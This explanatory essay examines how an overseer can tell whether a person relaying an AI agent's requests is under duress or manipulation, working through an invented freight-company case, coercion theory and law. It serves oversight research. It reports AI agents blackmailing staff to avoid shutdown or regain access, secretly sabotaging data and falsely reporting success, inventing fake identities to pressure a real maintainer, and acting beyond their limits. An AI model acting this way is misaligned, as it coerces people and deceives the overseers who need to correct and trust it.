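# Detecting when a person passing on an AI system's messages is under duress or manipulation

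## What happens when a person speaks for an AI system

People who work with AI systems pass on messages from those systems, such as recommendations, requests for access, warnings and occasionally demands. The recipient usually sees a colleague's name on the message and has to decide whether to act. Most of the time, the colleague has read the output, agrees with it and says so. But a person can also pass on a message under duress, because a threat leaves them no acceptable way to refuse, or after manipulation, because someone or something has deceived them or exploited a weakness. Detection means working out, as the recipient, whether either has happened.

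People come to speak for AI systems because they have permissions and abilities that the systems lack. An AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) has only the permissions its operators give it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what agents come back to people for, including approval of irreversible steps, passwords and other credentials, physical work, and someone to take responsibility for a judgement. It adds that an agent able to enlist a person can get past the technical limits on its own software.

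### The agent, the operator and the manager

In an invented case, a freight company runs an AI agent that maintains its servers. One evening the security team notices unusual traffic and cuts the agent's access to the outside network. At 3:10 a.m. the night-shift operator messages her manager to ask him to restore it. She writes that the overnight backups are failing because the agent cannot reach the off-site storage, that the unusual traffic was a routine software update, and that the morning's lorries will leave without valid customs records if nobody acts before six. She took all of these reasons from the agent, but she does not mention this in her message.

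The operator is the messenger, a person who passes on a message, request or demand that came from an AI system, whether or not they say that it did. The manager is the overseer, the person or body that receives the message and must decide whether to act on it. Neither definition assumes bad intent, and the agent may be right about the backups. The decision is still important because it concerns the agent's permissions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) lists the choice of an agent's permissions among the decisions through which AI persuasion could weaken human control of AI.

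The operator knows the machinery, but at night she depends on the agent to know what the machinery is doing. Many employees who speak for an AI system know less than she does. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance worked with systems that approved or refused loans, and had to explain the outcome to customers without knowing much about how the system reached it. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A recruiting director described another kind of pressure. Once the AI has recommended a candidate, anyone who prefers a different one has to justify that choice to the team.

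No AI system threatened or tricked anyone in those accounts. The pressure came from how employers had arranged the work. An overseer who treats a messenger's inability to explain the reasons as a sign of coercion would therefore suspect bankers who are doing their jobs. The sixteen interviews show that ordinary workplaces already have such messengers, but not how common they are.

When a public official passes on an AI system's message, it may carry legal force immediately. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from armed conflict in which officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking one demographic characteristic. A subordinate who receives such an approval sees an officer's order and has little standing to ask how the officer reached the decision. A court or minister may be able to ask, but may hear of the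 decision only after it has been carried out.

### Four questions about one message

The manager's doubts about the message from the night shift are likely to arrive as one general unease. They separate into four questions, each with a short name:

1. Authorship: who composed the message?
2. Identity: did the named person really send it?
3. Freedom: did that person act freely?
4. Merit: is the message true, and is the request wise?

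People are bad at recognizing that a machine wrote the words when a person speaks them. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had a graduate student repeat aloud, in real time, whatever a chatbot produced. Volunteers who believed she was another participant talked with her for ten minutes. Afterwards, 3 of 20 said they felt they had spoken to a computer, compared with 14 of 21 who had read chatbot replies on a screen. Chatbots were poor conversationalists then, and 15 of the 20 suspected that the student was acting or giving scripted answers. *The Body That Speaks*, a later account of this research, reports that listeners inferred social anxiety or play-acting but still took the words for her own. Current models would sound much less odd, so listeners would have less reason to suspect anything.

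The student had also agreed to the arrangement. A machine chose her words, but nobody was forcing or deceiving her. An overseer who finds that an AI system wrote a person's words therefore still doesn't know whether that person is acting freely.

Identity is the most familiar of the four, since organisations already check logins and call people back. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, point out that an intruder using stolen credentials leaves a trail that looks like the work of legitimate staff, and that an AI agent with access to those credentials could do the same. If that happened at the freight company, the operator may not even know about it, and there is no decision of hers to examine.

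It is harder to establish whether the person is speaking freely, because that depends on their state of mind. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a software gate that reviews an agent's proposed action can establish whether the action follows the rules, but can only estimate what the human behind it intends. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) similarly argues that a recorded authorisation does not by itself show that the act was informed, competent or uncoerced. Both arguments are about formal systems. A manager who phones the person can gather evidence that a software gate cannot, but will still have only an estimate.

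Merit is often the easiest question to check, because someone can test whether the backups are failing. It is also the question most likely to draw attention away from the others, since a busy manager mainly wants to know whether the problem is real.

Some of the answers can be reassuring when others are not. Suppose the agent has a record showing that the operator skipped a required safety check last week, and it writes to her that the record will go to her manager unless the network access is restored. The agent drafts the request, and she sends it from her own account. The backups really are failing, and restoring access is the right repair. The request is therefore sound and the named person did send it, but an AI system wrote it and she did not act freely. If the manager phones to ask whether the message is hers, she can truthfully say yes, and if he checks the backups, he will find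 a real fault. He restores the access without learning of the threat, and an agent that has just coerced an employee keeps running with more access than before.

### What the records leave out

An investigator who opens the logs the next day will find the operator's login, her message, the manager's approval and a changed network rule, all in order. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, describes the general problem in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*. Investigators can later find a fraudulent email in an inbox. But when an employee carries out an action that an AI tool recommended, the application's log shows a legitimate human decision, and few organisations link the AI conversation to that decision or even keep the conversation.

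OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, ranks this kind of influence among its ten main risks for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces the list, says that polished explanations have misled operators into approving harmful actions. It names an example for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. Such incidents may be rare, but the lack of an example is also what one would expect if the usual logs cannot reveal them. In an illustration from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an agent relies on a memory entry that an attacker has tampered with and reports that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, so a finance operator approves it. The accounts would show an authorised person making an authorised payment. A conventional security test might also find nothing, because an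 attacker can make an AI-enabled system fail at its purpose without breaking into any server or account, as *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues.

Record-keeping rules are mostly meant to check the AI system, not the state of mind of the person operating it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can verify whether a system operated according to its intended purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies an "attribution gap", meaning actions with valid credentials that nobody can trace back to a task a human authorised. The freight company has the opposite problem, because its investigator can trace the changed network rule to a person but not from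 that person to the agent.

Fuller logs would help. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still fail an audit if it omits approvals and the caller's identity, and argues that the origin of a human override must be recorded too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. With such records, the investigator could find the threat in the agent's outputs if someone thought to look and nobody had altered the file. Ditz and colleagues note that an AI system with access to the logs might hide its actions, and that coerced staff might do so too. Even an intact transcript shows only what the agent wrote to the operator, not how it affected her, and the manager probably has no transcript at all when deciding at ten past three.

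### The human in the loop

The company may feel protected because two people stood between the agent and the network. This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, approve or carry out an AI system's proposed actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. With agents, the user tends to take on all three roles while also wanting the job finished. Agents repeatedly ask for approval, and users stop reading the prompts closely, a problem known in the literature as approval fatigue.

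Fatigue weakens an operator's attention, and a company can reduce it with rest and better screens. Duress and manipulation can affect even an alert operator. She may review the request carefully and still send it because she is afraid, or because everything she knows about the fault came from the agent. Levy and colleagues observe that research on AI control, which designs ways to get safe work out of models that may be hostile, generally assumes that human oversight is reliable though scarce, and does not treat it as something an AI system might attack. The manager makes the same assumption if he reasons that a human has already looked at the request. He is treating the operator as an independent check on the agent when she may be repeating what the agent says.

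### Base rates and false alarms

The manager could treat every such request as suspect. Whether that is sensible depends on how often messengers really are under pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, which means picking out cues of a real problem from normal activity. Monitoring messengers fits the same description. An overseer can miss a real case or raise a false alarm by flagging a messenger who was acting freely.

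How many flags turn out to be false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing looked for is among all the cases examined. Suppose a large organisation handles 10,000 relayed requests a year and 10 of them come from people under duress or manipulation. Suppose too that it has a very good check, which catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. The check will flag 9 real cases and about 500 people who were acting freely, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are genuine. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests came from people under pressure, the same check would flag 900 real cases and 450 false ones, and two flags in three would be genuine. In general, with base rate b, detection rate h and false-alarm rate f, the genuine share of flags is

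b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

There is no good estimate of b, the base rate of pressure, for people who speak for AI systems. An overseer can still learn from the formula that a check that does very well on a balanced set of test cases may produce almost nothing but false alarms in an office where pressure is rare. False alarms delay urgent repairs and lead colleagues to question an honest operator's motives. After many of them, the manager stops taking alarms seriously.

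The nearest tested safeguard shows the same trade-off with real people. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants made decisions while chatting with an AI model. In half of each person's chats, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home folder, and it succeeded 65.4% of the time. For some participants, a second model, the warden, read along and privately warned the user when it detected manipulation. The warnings cut the success rate to 30.4%. But the warden also warned people about honest assistants, and the rate at which those assistants led users to the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. Some of that loss was mild. When an honest assistant asked for folder access, users with a warden typically offered something narrower, such as uploading the specific files.

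Half the chats in the experiment were hostile, a far higher share than a normal workplace is likely to see. If preventing a bad decision matters as much as spoiling a good one, then by these figures the warden does more good than harm only where at least one chat in five is hostile. If a bad decision does a hundred times as much harm as a spoiled good one, which is easy to imagine when the request concerns an agent's network access, the threshold drops to about one in 400. This is a rough calculation from one pair of models and four laboratory tasks, but it suggests that an overseer should tolerate many more false alarms for some requests than for others.

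The warden also shows its warnings only to the person chatting with the AI system, so an overseer such as the manager, who later receives that person's message, sees none of them. The warnings would do little to help an operator under threat, who already knows what is happening to her.

Tested procedures that the manager could use are hard to find. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents. Levy and colleagues write that the threat AI persuasion poses to human control is acknowledged but not yet systematically studied. Most of the usable evidence comes from people who faced a similar problem before AI: alarm companies, hostage negotiators, analysts of prisoners' statements, officials who interview people in private, and bank staff whose customers insist that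 they are not being defrauded. Their methods were developed to deal with human captors and swindlers, who seldom had any role in running the receiving organisation's mail and logs, whereas the freight company's agent may well maintain both.

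## When is a messenger acting freely?

Before the manager borrows a method from hostage negotiators or banks, he needs to know what he is trying to detect. People send messages for many reasons they did not choose, such as fear of the boss, a wish to please, or a habit of trusting what they read on a screen. Philosophers and judges have long distinguished influences that undermine a decision from those that don't, but they disagree about several cases that matter here.

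Five people at the freight company might each write to the manager to ask that the agent control its own network access from now on.

- The night-shift operator writes because the agent has again threatened to send the manager the record of her skipped safety check.
- A contractor writes because the agent, which processes invoices, has offered to approve one that he padded.
- A backup engineer writes because the agent has shown him figures for failed backups. The figures are false.
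- A dispatcher has chatted with the agent every night for months and has few other people to talk to. The agent has told him that the chats will stop if its access stays restricted, and that he would be letting it down.
- A systems architect has read the agent's argument for the change, looked for holes in it, compared it with fault reports that the agent had no hand in, and found it sound.

### Threats, offers and baselines

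Duress depends on a threat, and most modern work on what makes something a threat goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, one party coerces another when six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to keep the other person from doing something.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to that person.
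3. According to the claim, doing the thing will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it.
4. The person finds the claim credible.
5. The person does not do the thing.
6. Part of the person's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The operator's case fits because the agent aims to keep her from staying silent, it has told her the consequences of silence, she believes it, and she writes partly to keep the record away from the manager.

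An ordinary sale also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing, though, since a customer who doesn't pay the salesman gets no holiday. Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, which is how things would normally go for the person. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave them worse off than the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, while the salesman is making an offer because people don't normally get holidays they haven't bought. The contractor has also received an offer, because if he refuses, the agent rejects his padded invoice, which is what should have happened anyway.

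"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a man proposes to skip today's beating if the man performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would say the man was coerced. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. In another of his examples, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a drug dealer threatens to cut off an addicted customer. The customer has no moral claim to the drugs, but expects them and would rather have them, so by Nozick's rule the dealer is making a threat. The dispatcher is in a similar position. Nobody owes him the agent's company, but he has come to count on it, and now it depends on his sending a message.

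Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, still the usual starting point for this debate, sets a stricter test. A proposal is coercive only if it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating a right, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, the dispatcher is not coerced, because he has no right to the conversations.

On a strict reading, Wertheimer's test puts the operator in the same class as the contractor, which seems wrong. If she skipped a required safety check, her manager arguably ought to hear about it, so an agent that reports her leaves her no worse off than she ought to be. The agent is therefore offering to hide her mistake in return for a favour.

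English contract law avoids this result by looking at the demand as well as the threat. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (Respondent) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd (Appellant)* (2021), the judges agreed that a person who wants to escape a contract on grounds of duress must show that the threat or pressure was illegitimate and that it caused them to sign. If the pressure was economic, the person must also show that they had no reasonable alternative. The judges also agreed that a threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate, partly because blackmail often consists of such a threat. 39 Essex Chambers' *Landmark Decision on the Scope of Economic Duress in English Contract Law* (2021) notes that in such cases the judges focused on the nature and justification of the demand. This approach fits the operator's case much better, because it is improper for the agent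 to trade its silence for network access, even though reporting a skipped check may be entirely proper.

That case shows that harsh pressure may still be legitimate. An airline cut a travel agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, which would have put the agency out of business. To survive, the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission. Nobody disputed that the agency had no reasonable alternative, but it still lost because the airline genuinely believed that it owed nothing and, in the majority's view, had not behaved reprehensibly.

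How bad a threat must be to count as duress also depends on the purpose of the judgment. English criminal law excuses a crime committed under duress only if the threat was of death or serious injury. In *R v Singh* the Court of Appeal held that a threat to expose someone's adultery was not enough, so a threat to expose a skipped safety check would presumably not be enough either. But in contract law the threat need only be one reason among several. In *Barton v Armstrong* a businessman got out of a deal that he had signed after death threats, although he would probably have signed it anyway. Wertheimer held that the right baseline depends on the kind of dispute. The manager wants to know whether a threat helped to produce the message in front of him, and for that purpose something like the *Barton* standard seems right. The operator counts as being under duress if she can see no acceptable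 way out, even if a judge would think that she should have owned up.

Some offers are more suspect than the contractor's. The philosopher David Zimmerman described an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. Zimmerman concluded that the offer was coercive because, although the wages are better than nothing, they are worse than what the person would have had without the employer's interference. An agent that processes invoices could similarly hold up a contractor's legitimate payments for a month, then offer to release them in exchange for a favour, and an overseer who looked only at the final exchange would mistake it for a bribe.

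### Accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), describes several attempts to define manipulation, each with awkward counterexamples.

On one influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines its online form as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting weak points in how they decide. The engineer's case fits this definition well, since he doesn't know that the agent invented the figures. The dispatcher's case fits badly, because he knows what the agent wants and can probably tell that it is using his guilt to get it. Noggle makes the same point about nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. Some philosophers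 reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The engineer has a false belief. Whether the dispatcher has a faulty emotion depends on whether a person can really let an AI system down, which is disputed. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and says it avoids counterexamples that defeated rival accounts, but argues that it fails too.

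A third idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers things like subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but almost nothing that happens in an office. The engineer reasons well when he sees bad figures, infers a fault and proposes a repair, and the deception would fail if he were worse at his job. If the idea covers every influence other than rational argument, it includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, suggests instead that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons to make them do so badly, which describes the engineer much better.

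None of this easily explains the dispatcher's case, which is why some philosophers add non-coercive pressure as a separate form of manipulation. Their standard example is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Noggle tries to unify pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is acting against one's better judgement. If the dispatcher thinks the request unwise but sends it anyway to keep the peace, he is manipulated on Noggle's theory. If he decided after weighing it up that the friendship is worth it, it is less clear what the mistake would be.

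The main accounts classify the five as follows:

| Messenger | Duress | Hidden influence | Trickery | Bypassed reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (blackmail) | Yes for Nozick; doubtful for Wertheimer | No | No | No |
| Contractor (bribe) | No, unless the agent created his need | No | No | No |
| Engineer (false data) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dispatcher (dependence) | Yes for Nozick; no for Wertheimer | Mostly no | Only if his guilt is misplaced | Only on a loose reading |
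| Architect (sound argument) | No | No | No | No |

It is also unclear whether an AI system can manipulate anyone, since many definitions require intention. Noggle notes that one can drop the requirement, say that software only does something resembling manipulation, or trace the fault to designers who took too little care. Klenk proposes that manipulation is influencing people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons, which software could do without intending anything. The manager doesn't have to settle this question to decide about the request, because it makes no difference to that decision whether false figures came from a scheme or a broken sensor. He does have to settle it before deciding what to do about the agent, since a broken sensor needs replacing, but an agent that invents evidence should probably not be running at all.

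An overseer may also act on a manipulated messenger's word without believing it. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a hospital bed fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer takes him to a psychiatrist and asks her to admit him. She realizes he is faking, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The manager at the freight company would be in the same position if a rule required network access to be restored whenever two engineers reported failing backups.

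### Undue influence, orders and overreliance

Undue influence, the abuse of trust or dependence to obtain someone's consent, is the legal idea closest to the dispatcher's situation. Judges developed it because duress originally covered little beyond physical violence. 33 Bedford Row's *Undue Influence* quotes the phrase courts have repeated since 1807, that the law will investigate "how the intention was produced". Undue influence requires neither a threat nor a lie. Someone who relies on another person for advice, care or company may agree to things they would otherwise refuse, and the wrong lies in exploiting that reliance. An overseer can use the idea even if no court would ever find that a chatbot had exerted undue influence.

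Obedience to orders can look like duress from outside. Suppose the operator's supervisor has told her to forward whatever the agent asks for, and she does so because people who ignore instructions lose their jobs. Under Wertheimer's test, this is not coercion if the instruction is proper, since employers may dismiss people who won't do their work. She is then acting freely, but the manager can learn from her message only what the supervisor wants, not what she thinks. If the order were improper, the same fear of dismissal might amount to duress.

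Overreliance means trusting a machine more than its record or the situation justifies. An operator who passes on the agent's diagnosis unread because the last fifty were right has not been threatened or lied to. Her case is close to manipulation, and on Klenk's view, whether it counts depends on the influencer rather than on her. If the agent's builders trained it to sound certain and didn't care whether it was right, Klenk might call the result manipulation, even though her state of mind would be the same.

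Honest persuasion means offering reasons that the other person can examine and not holding back facts that would change their mind. A case can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead through what it leaves out, which is why the architect's fault reports are important. If he had checked the agent's argument only against material that the agent picked for him, his situation might have been much closer to the engineer's than he realised.

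### Why an unfree message counts for less

Some philosophers would not call all these people unfree. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and Sarah Buss has made the related point that manipulators usually leave their victims to make the choice themselves. The case for discounting an unfree messenger's word can do without a theory of autonomy. It runs:

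1. A message gives the overseer its content and also the fact that this person backs it.
2. A person's backing is evidence that a request is sound only if they would have been less likely to back an unsound one.
3. A messenger under an effective threat would back the request either way. So would one who sees only what a manipulator chooses to show.
4. So an unfree messenger's backing is little or no evidence that the request is sound.
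5. An overseer should give a message only as much weight as the evidence supports.
6. The overseer should therefore set the backing aside and judge the content on other evidence.

Even a small chance of coercion can nearly halve the evidential weight of an operator's backing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the operator, acting freely, would back 90% of sound requests and 10% of unsound ones. Her backing is then nine times as likely if the request is sound, so a manager who began at even odds should end up 90% confident that it is. Under a threat she cannot resist, she backs everything, and he should stay at 50%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such a threat, whatever the merits of the request, he should expect her to back 91% of sound requests (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) and 19% of unsound ones (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1). The ratio falls from 9 to about 4.8, and his confidence should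 be about 83%.

The third premise is the weakest. Few threats are irresistible, and an operator who would send a doubtful request to protect her job might well refuse to send one that could get a driver killed. The manager can therefore still infer from her backing that the request did not seem bad enough to her to make confessing the better choice. The premise also applies to some messengers who are acting freely. The contractor would back a sound or an unsound request for the same fee, and the obedient operator would forward either, so the manager should discount their backing for the same reason. The unfree messengers differ in how he should treat them afterwards, since the threatened operator and the engineer need help and the contractor may need a disciplinary hearing.

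People can tell the truth under pressure. When the operator first wrote, the backups really were failing, and a manager who dismissed her report because of the threat would have lost the customs records. The manager can't treat her endorsement as evidence while she is under pressure, but he can still use whatever he can check without her. He can call the storage provider and ask whether last night's files arrived. If they didn't, there is a fault, regardless of who asked him to fix it.

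The manager cannot confirm everything this way. He may have only her word, or the agent's word relayed through her, that the unusual traffic was a routine update. Whether to grant a request for lasting control over network access depends on whether the agent is trustworthy, which the storage provider can't tell him. Even when the content of a message turns out to be true, the pressure on her still matters because it shows how the agent behaves. If the manager learns that the agent has been blackmailing staff, he has a strong reason to refuse it more access and to get the backups running some other way.

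### Is agreement with an AI a sign of manipulation?

The architect's request will alarm some people more than the other requests because he seems to mean it. They might reason that no clear-headed person would let an AI agent control its own network access, that the architect wants exactly this, and that the agent must therefore have manipulated him. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the agent's argument is bad, which is what the manager needs to find out. It also leaves the architect no defence, since they would treat a persuasive answer as evidence of how thoroughly he had been manipulated.

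Agreement may still be weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose the agent has manipulated 1% of the staff and all of them agree with it, while 30% of the others would agree after studying the argument. Then learning that someone agrees raises the chance that they were manipulated from 1% to about 3%. The circular argument that anyone who agrees must have been manipulated assumes that the 30% is zero.

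Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over *Phishing for Phools*, a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller criticised manipulative marketing. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from shoppers' choices that they thought irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not this was fair to the book, Noggle warns more generally that the idea that manipulation undermines free choice can become a way to dismiss the free choices of people one disagrees with.

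The law of undue influence has a better method. According to *Undue Influence* (2002), a claimant can raise a presumption of undue influence without proving that anyone exerted it, if she shows both a relationship of confidence and a transaction clearly to her disadvantage. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge*, which concerned wives who had mortgaged the family home to cover their husbands' debts, the House of Lords reworded the second requirement, so that the transaction must be one that friendship, relationship or charity does not readily explain. A strange decision is therefore not enough by itself, and the other side can still rebut the presumption with evidence that the person decided freely.

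The manager can use the same two-part structure. The request to let an agent control its own access is unusual enough to need explaining, so he looks for separate evidence of how the messenger came to support it. He might ask whether all of the messenger's information came from the agent, whether the agent discouraged the messenger from talking to colleagues, and whether the messenger relies on the agent for something he would hate to lose. These questions would make equal sense for someone who had concluded that the agent should have less authority, which suggests they are not circular. The dispatcher and the architect asked for the same thing, but only the dispatcher's answers would be worrying.

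This method could fail if the AI system is persuasive enough. The system might produce an unsound argument whose flaw neither the architect nor anyone he consults can find, and then nothing about how he formed his view would look wrong. The manager can reasonably require a second review of every request to widen the agent's powers, because mistakes there can do serious harm. The rule applies no matter who sends the request, so it doesn't imply that the sender has lost their judgement.

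### Whether the messenger knows

A threat works only if the victim knows about it, so Nozick's conditions for coercion require the coercer to communicate the threat and the victim to believe it. A person under duress could therefore tell the overseer what is happening, and may badly want to, if there is a safe way to do it. A code word agreed in advance or a conversation out of the agent's reach might be enough.

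A messenger may not want to signal that something is wrong. The operator can't alert her manager to the blackmail without revealing that there is something to blackmail her with, and he is the person the agent has threatened to tell. She is more likely to use a code word if she expects the company to be lenient about the skipped check. The contractor knows exactly what is happening and has strong reasons to keep quiet.

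Deception works only while the victim doesn't know about it. The engineer may have memorised the company's code word and be willing to use it, but he will never think he has a reason to. If the manager takes him aside and asks whether anyone is forcing him to write, he will say no and mean it. The dispatcher is somewhere in between, since he can feel the pressure but might describe it as loyalty. Courts have partly addressed this by expecting vulnerable people to get independent advice before signing, and fraud investigators have had to find ways to reach victims who are sure nothing is wrong. In the engineer's case, the manager's best chance of detecting the deception is to compare the backup figures with a source the agent cannot alter.

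## Evidence that AI systems pressure or sway people

Nobody has confirmed a real case like the night-shift operator's, in which an AI system coerces a person into carrying its demands to someone with authority over it, but there is evidence about parts of such a case. In simulations, AI models have blackmailed fictional executives and misled fictional colleagues. During a government test, a model pressured a real person who was not involved in the test. In ordinary use, people have sent messages that a chatbot wrote for them and regretted it immediately. Simulations can show what a model will try, but only the government test and ordinary use can show how real people respond, and neither has yet included a threat to a messenger.

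### Blackmail in simulations

The best-known evidence about threats is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers to work as email agents at fictional companies. In the main scenario, described in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025), the model typically had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and could read the company's emails. It could learn from them that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, the highest of the five rates charted in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*; the lowest was 79%. One message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

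The threat of replacement clearly made a difference, because no model blackmailed anyone in the control runs without it. But the researchers had also closed off most alternatives to blackmail. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. Models also blackmailed less often when they suspected the scenario was fake. The freight company's manager therefore can't use the 96% figure to estimate how often an agent in a real office would threaten someone.

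In a companion scenario, nobody threatened the model. The company deploying it had adopted a strategy that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked the plans, at rates from 4% to 100%. So an overseer can't assume that an agent will behave just because nobody plans to switch it off.

The model threatened Kyle directly because he could cancel the shutdown. The freight company's agent threatens an operator who can't restore its access, and relies on her to convince a manager who can. She might confess instead, or write so oddly that the manager becomes suspicious. The simulations did not test whether a model would choose such an indirect plan, and because Kyle was fictional, they could not test whether a person would give in.

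Newer models do much better on the blackmail test. According to Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. Anthropic ran most of its retraining experiments on models whose initial training predated the scenario's publication, so those models could not have improved simply by having read about it. Improving the quality of the example answers used in training consistently produced gains. Graves adds that examples of correct behaviour did little by themselves, and that teaching models the reasons for the behaviour worked far better.

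### Agents that mislead the people they work with

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later looked for other failures by testing models from six companies in fictional workplaces, and presented four kinds of misconduct. In one, agents coached people to disclose confidential information. This is the closest these simulations come to an AI system using a messenger, although coaching someone is very different from coercing them.

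Another of the four shows how an honest employee could pass on an agent's lie. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It objected twice to a planned experiment on a model's capacity for introspection. The project lead, Maya, restricted its posting permissions and went ahead. Gemini reasoned that the team would just restart the job if it was cancelled, and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, let the job run for three hours, and reported that the job had completed successfully.

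If Maya had forwarded that summary, she would have been in the same position as the backup engineer with his false figures. Before release, she asked specific questions, including whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes. Gemini then admitted what it had done. It later wrote that her questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". The questions worked because Gemini was unwilling to lie outright, which an overseer can't count on.

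Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did so once, and the other ten models never did. Because 20 runs is a small sample, a model that never interfered secretly in them could still have a true rate as high as 16%, by the researchers' statistical method. The comparison is also unfair to Gemini, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it out on that model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

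### Agents that pressured real people

Two incidents in 2026 involved real targets. In one of them, in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In the most serious run, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes and a maintainer decides which to accept. The maintainer had no connection with the test. The model created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code.

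The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm. It counted 19 actions across all the runs that went beyond the test's limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5. That model exceeded those limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

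The maintainer was an overseer, and the model sought other people's support for its request. It had no one to pass on its messages, so it invented supporters. Because such supporters may not exist, it makes sense to establish their identity before asking whether they are acting freely. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the agent also acted without a supporter. GPT-5.5 concluded that its user, a startup founder, was misleading his investors, and it warned them from his laptop while he was away.

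The freight company's manager at least knows that the operator exists, because she works for him. If a company checks identities well, an agent may have more reason to use a real employee than Mythos 5 had. This is a guess about incentives, and nobody has observed it.

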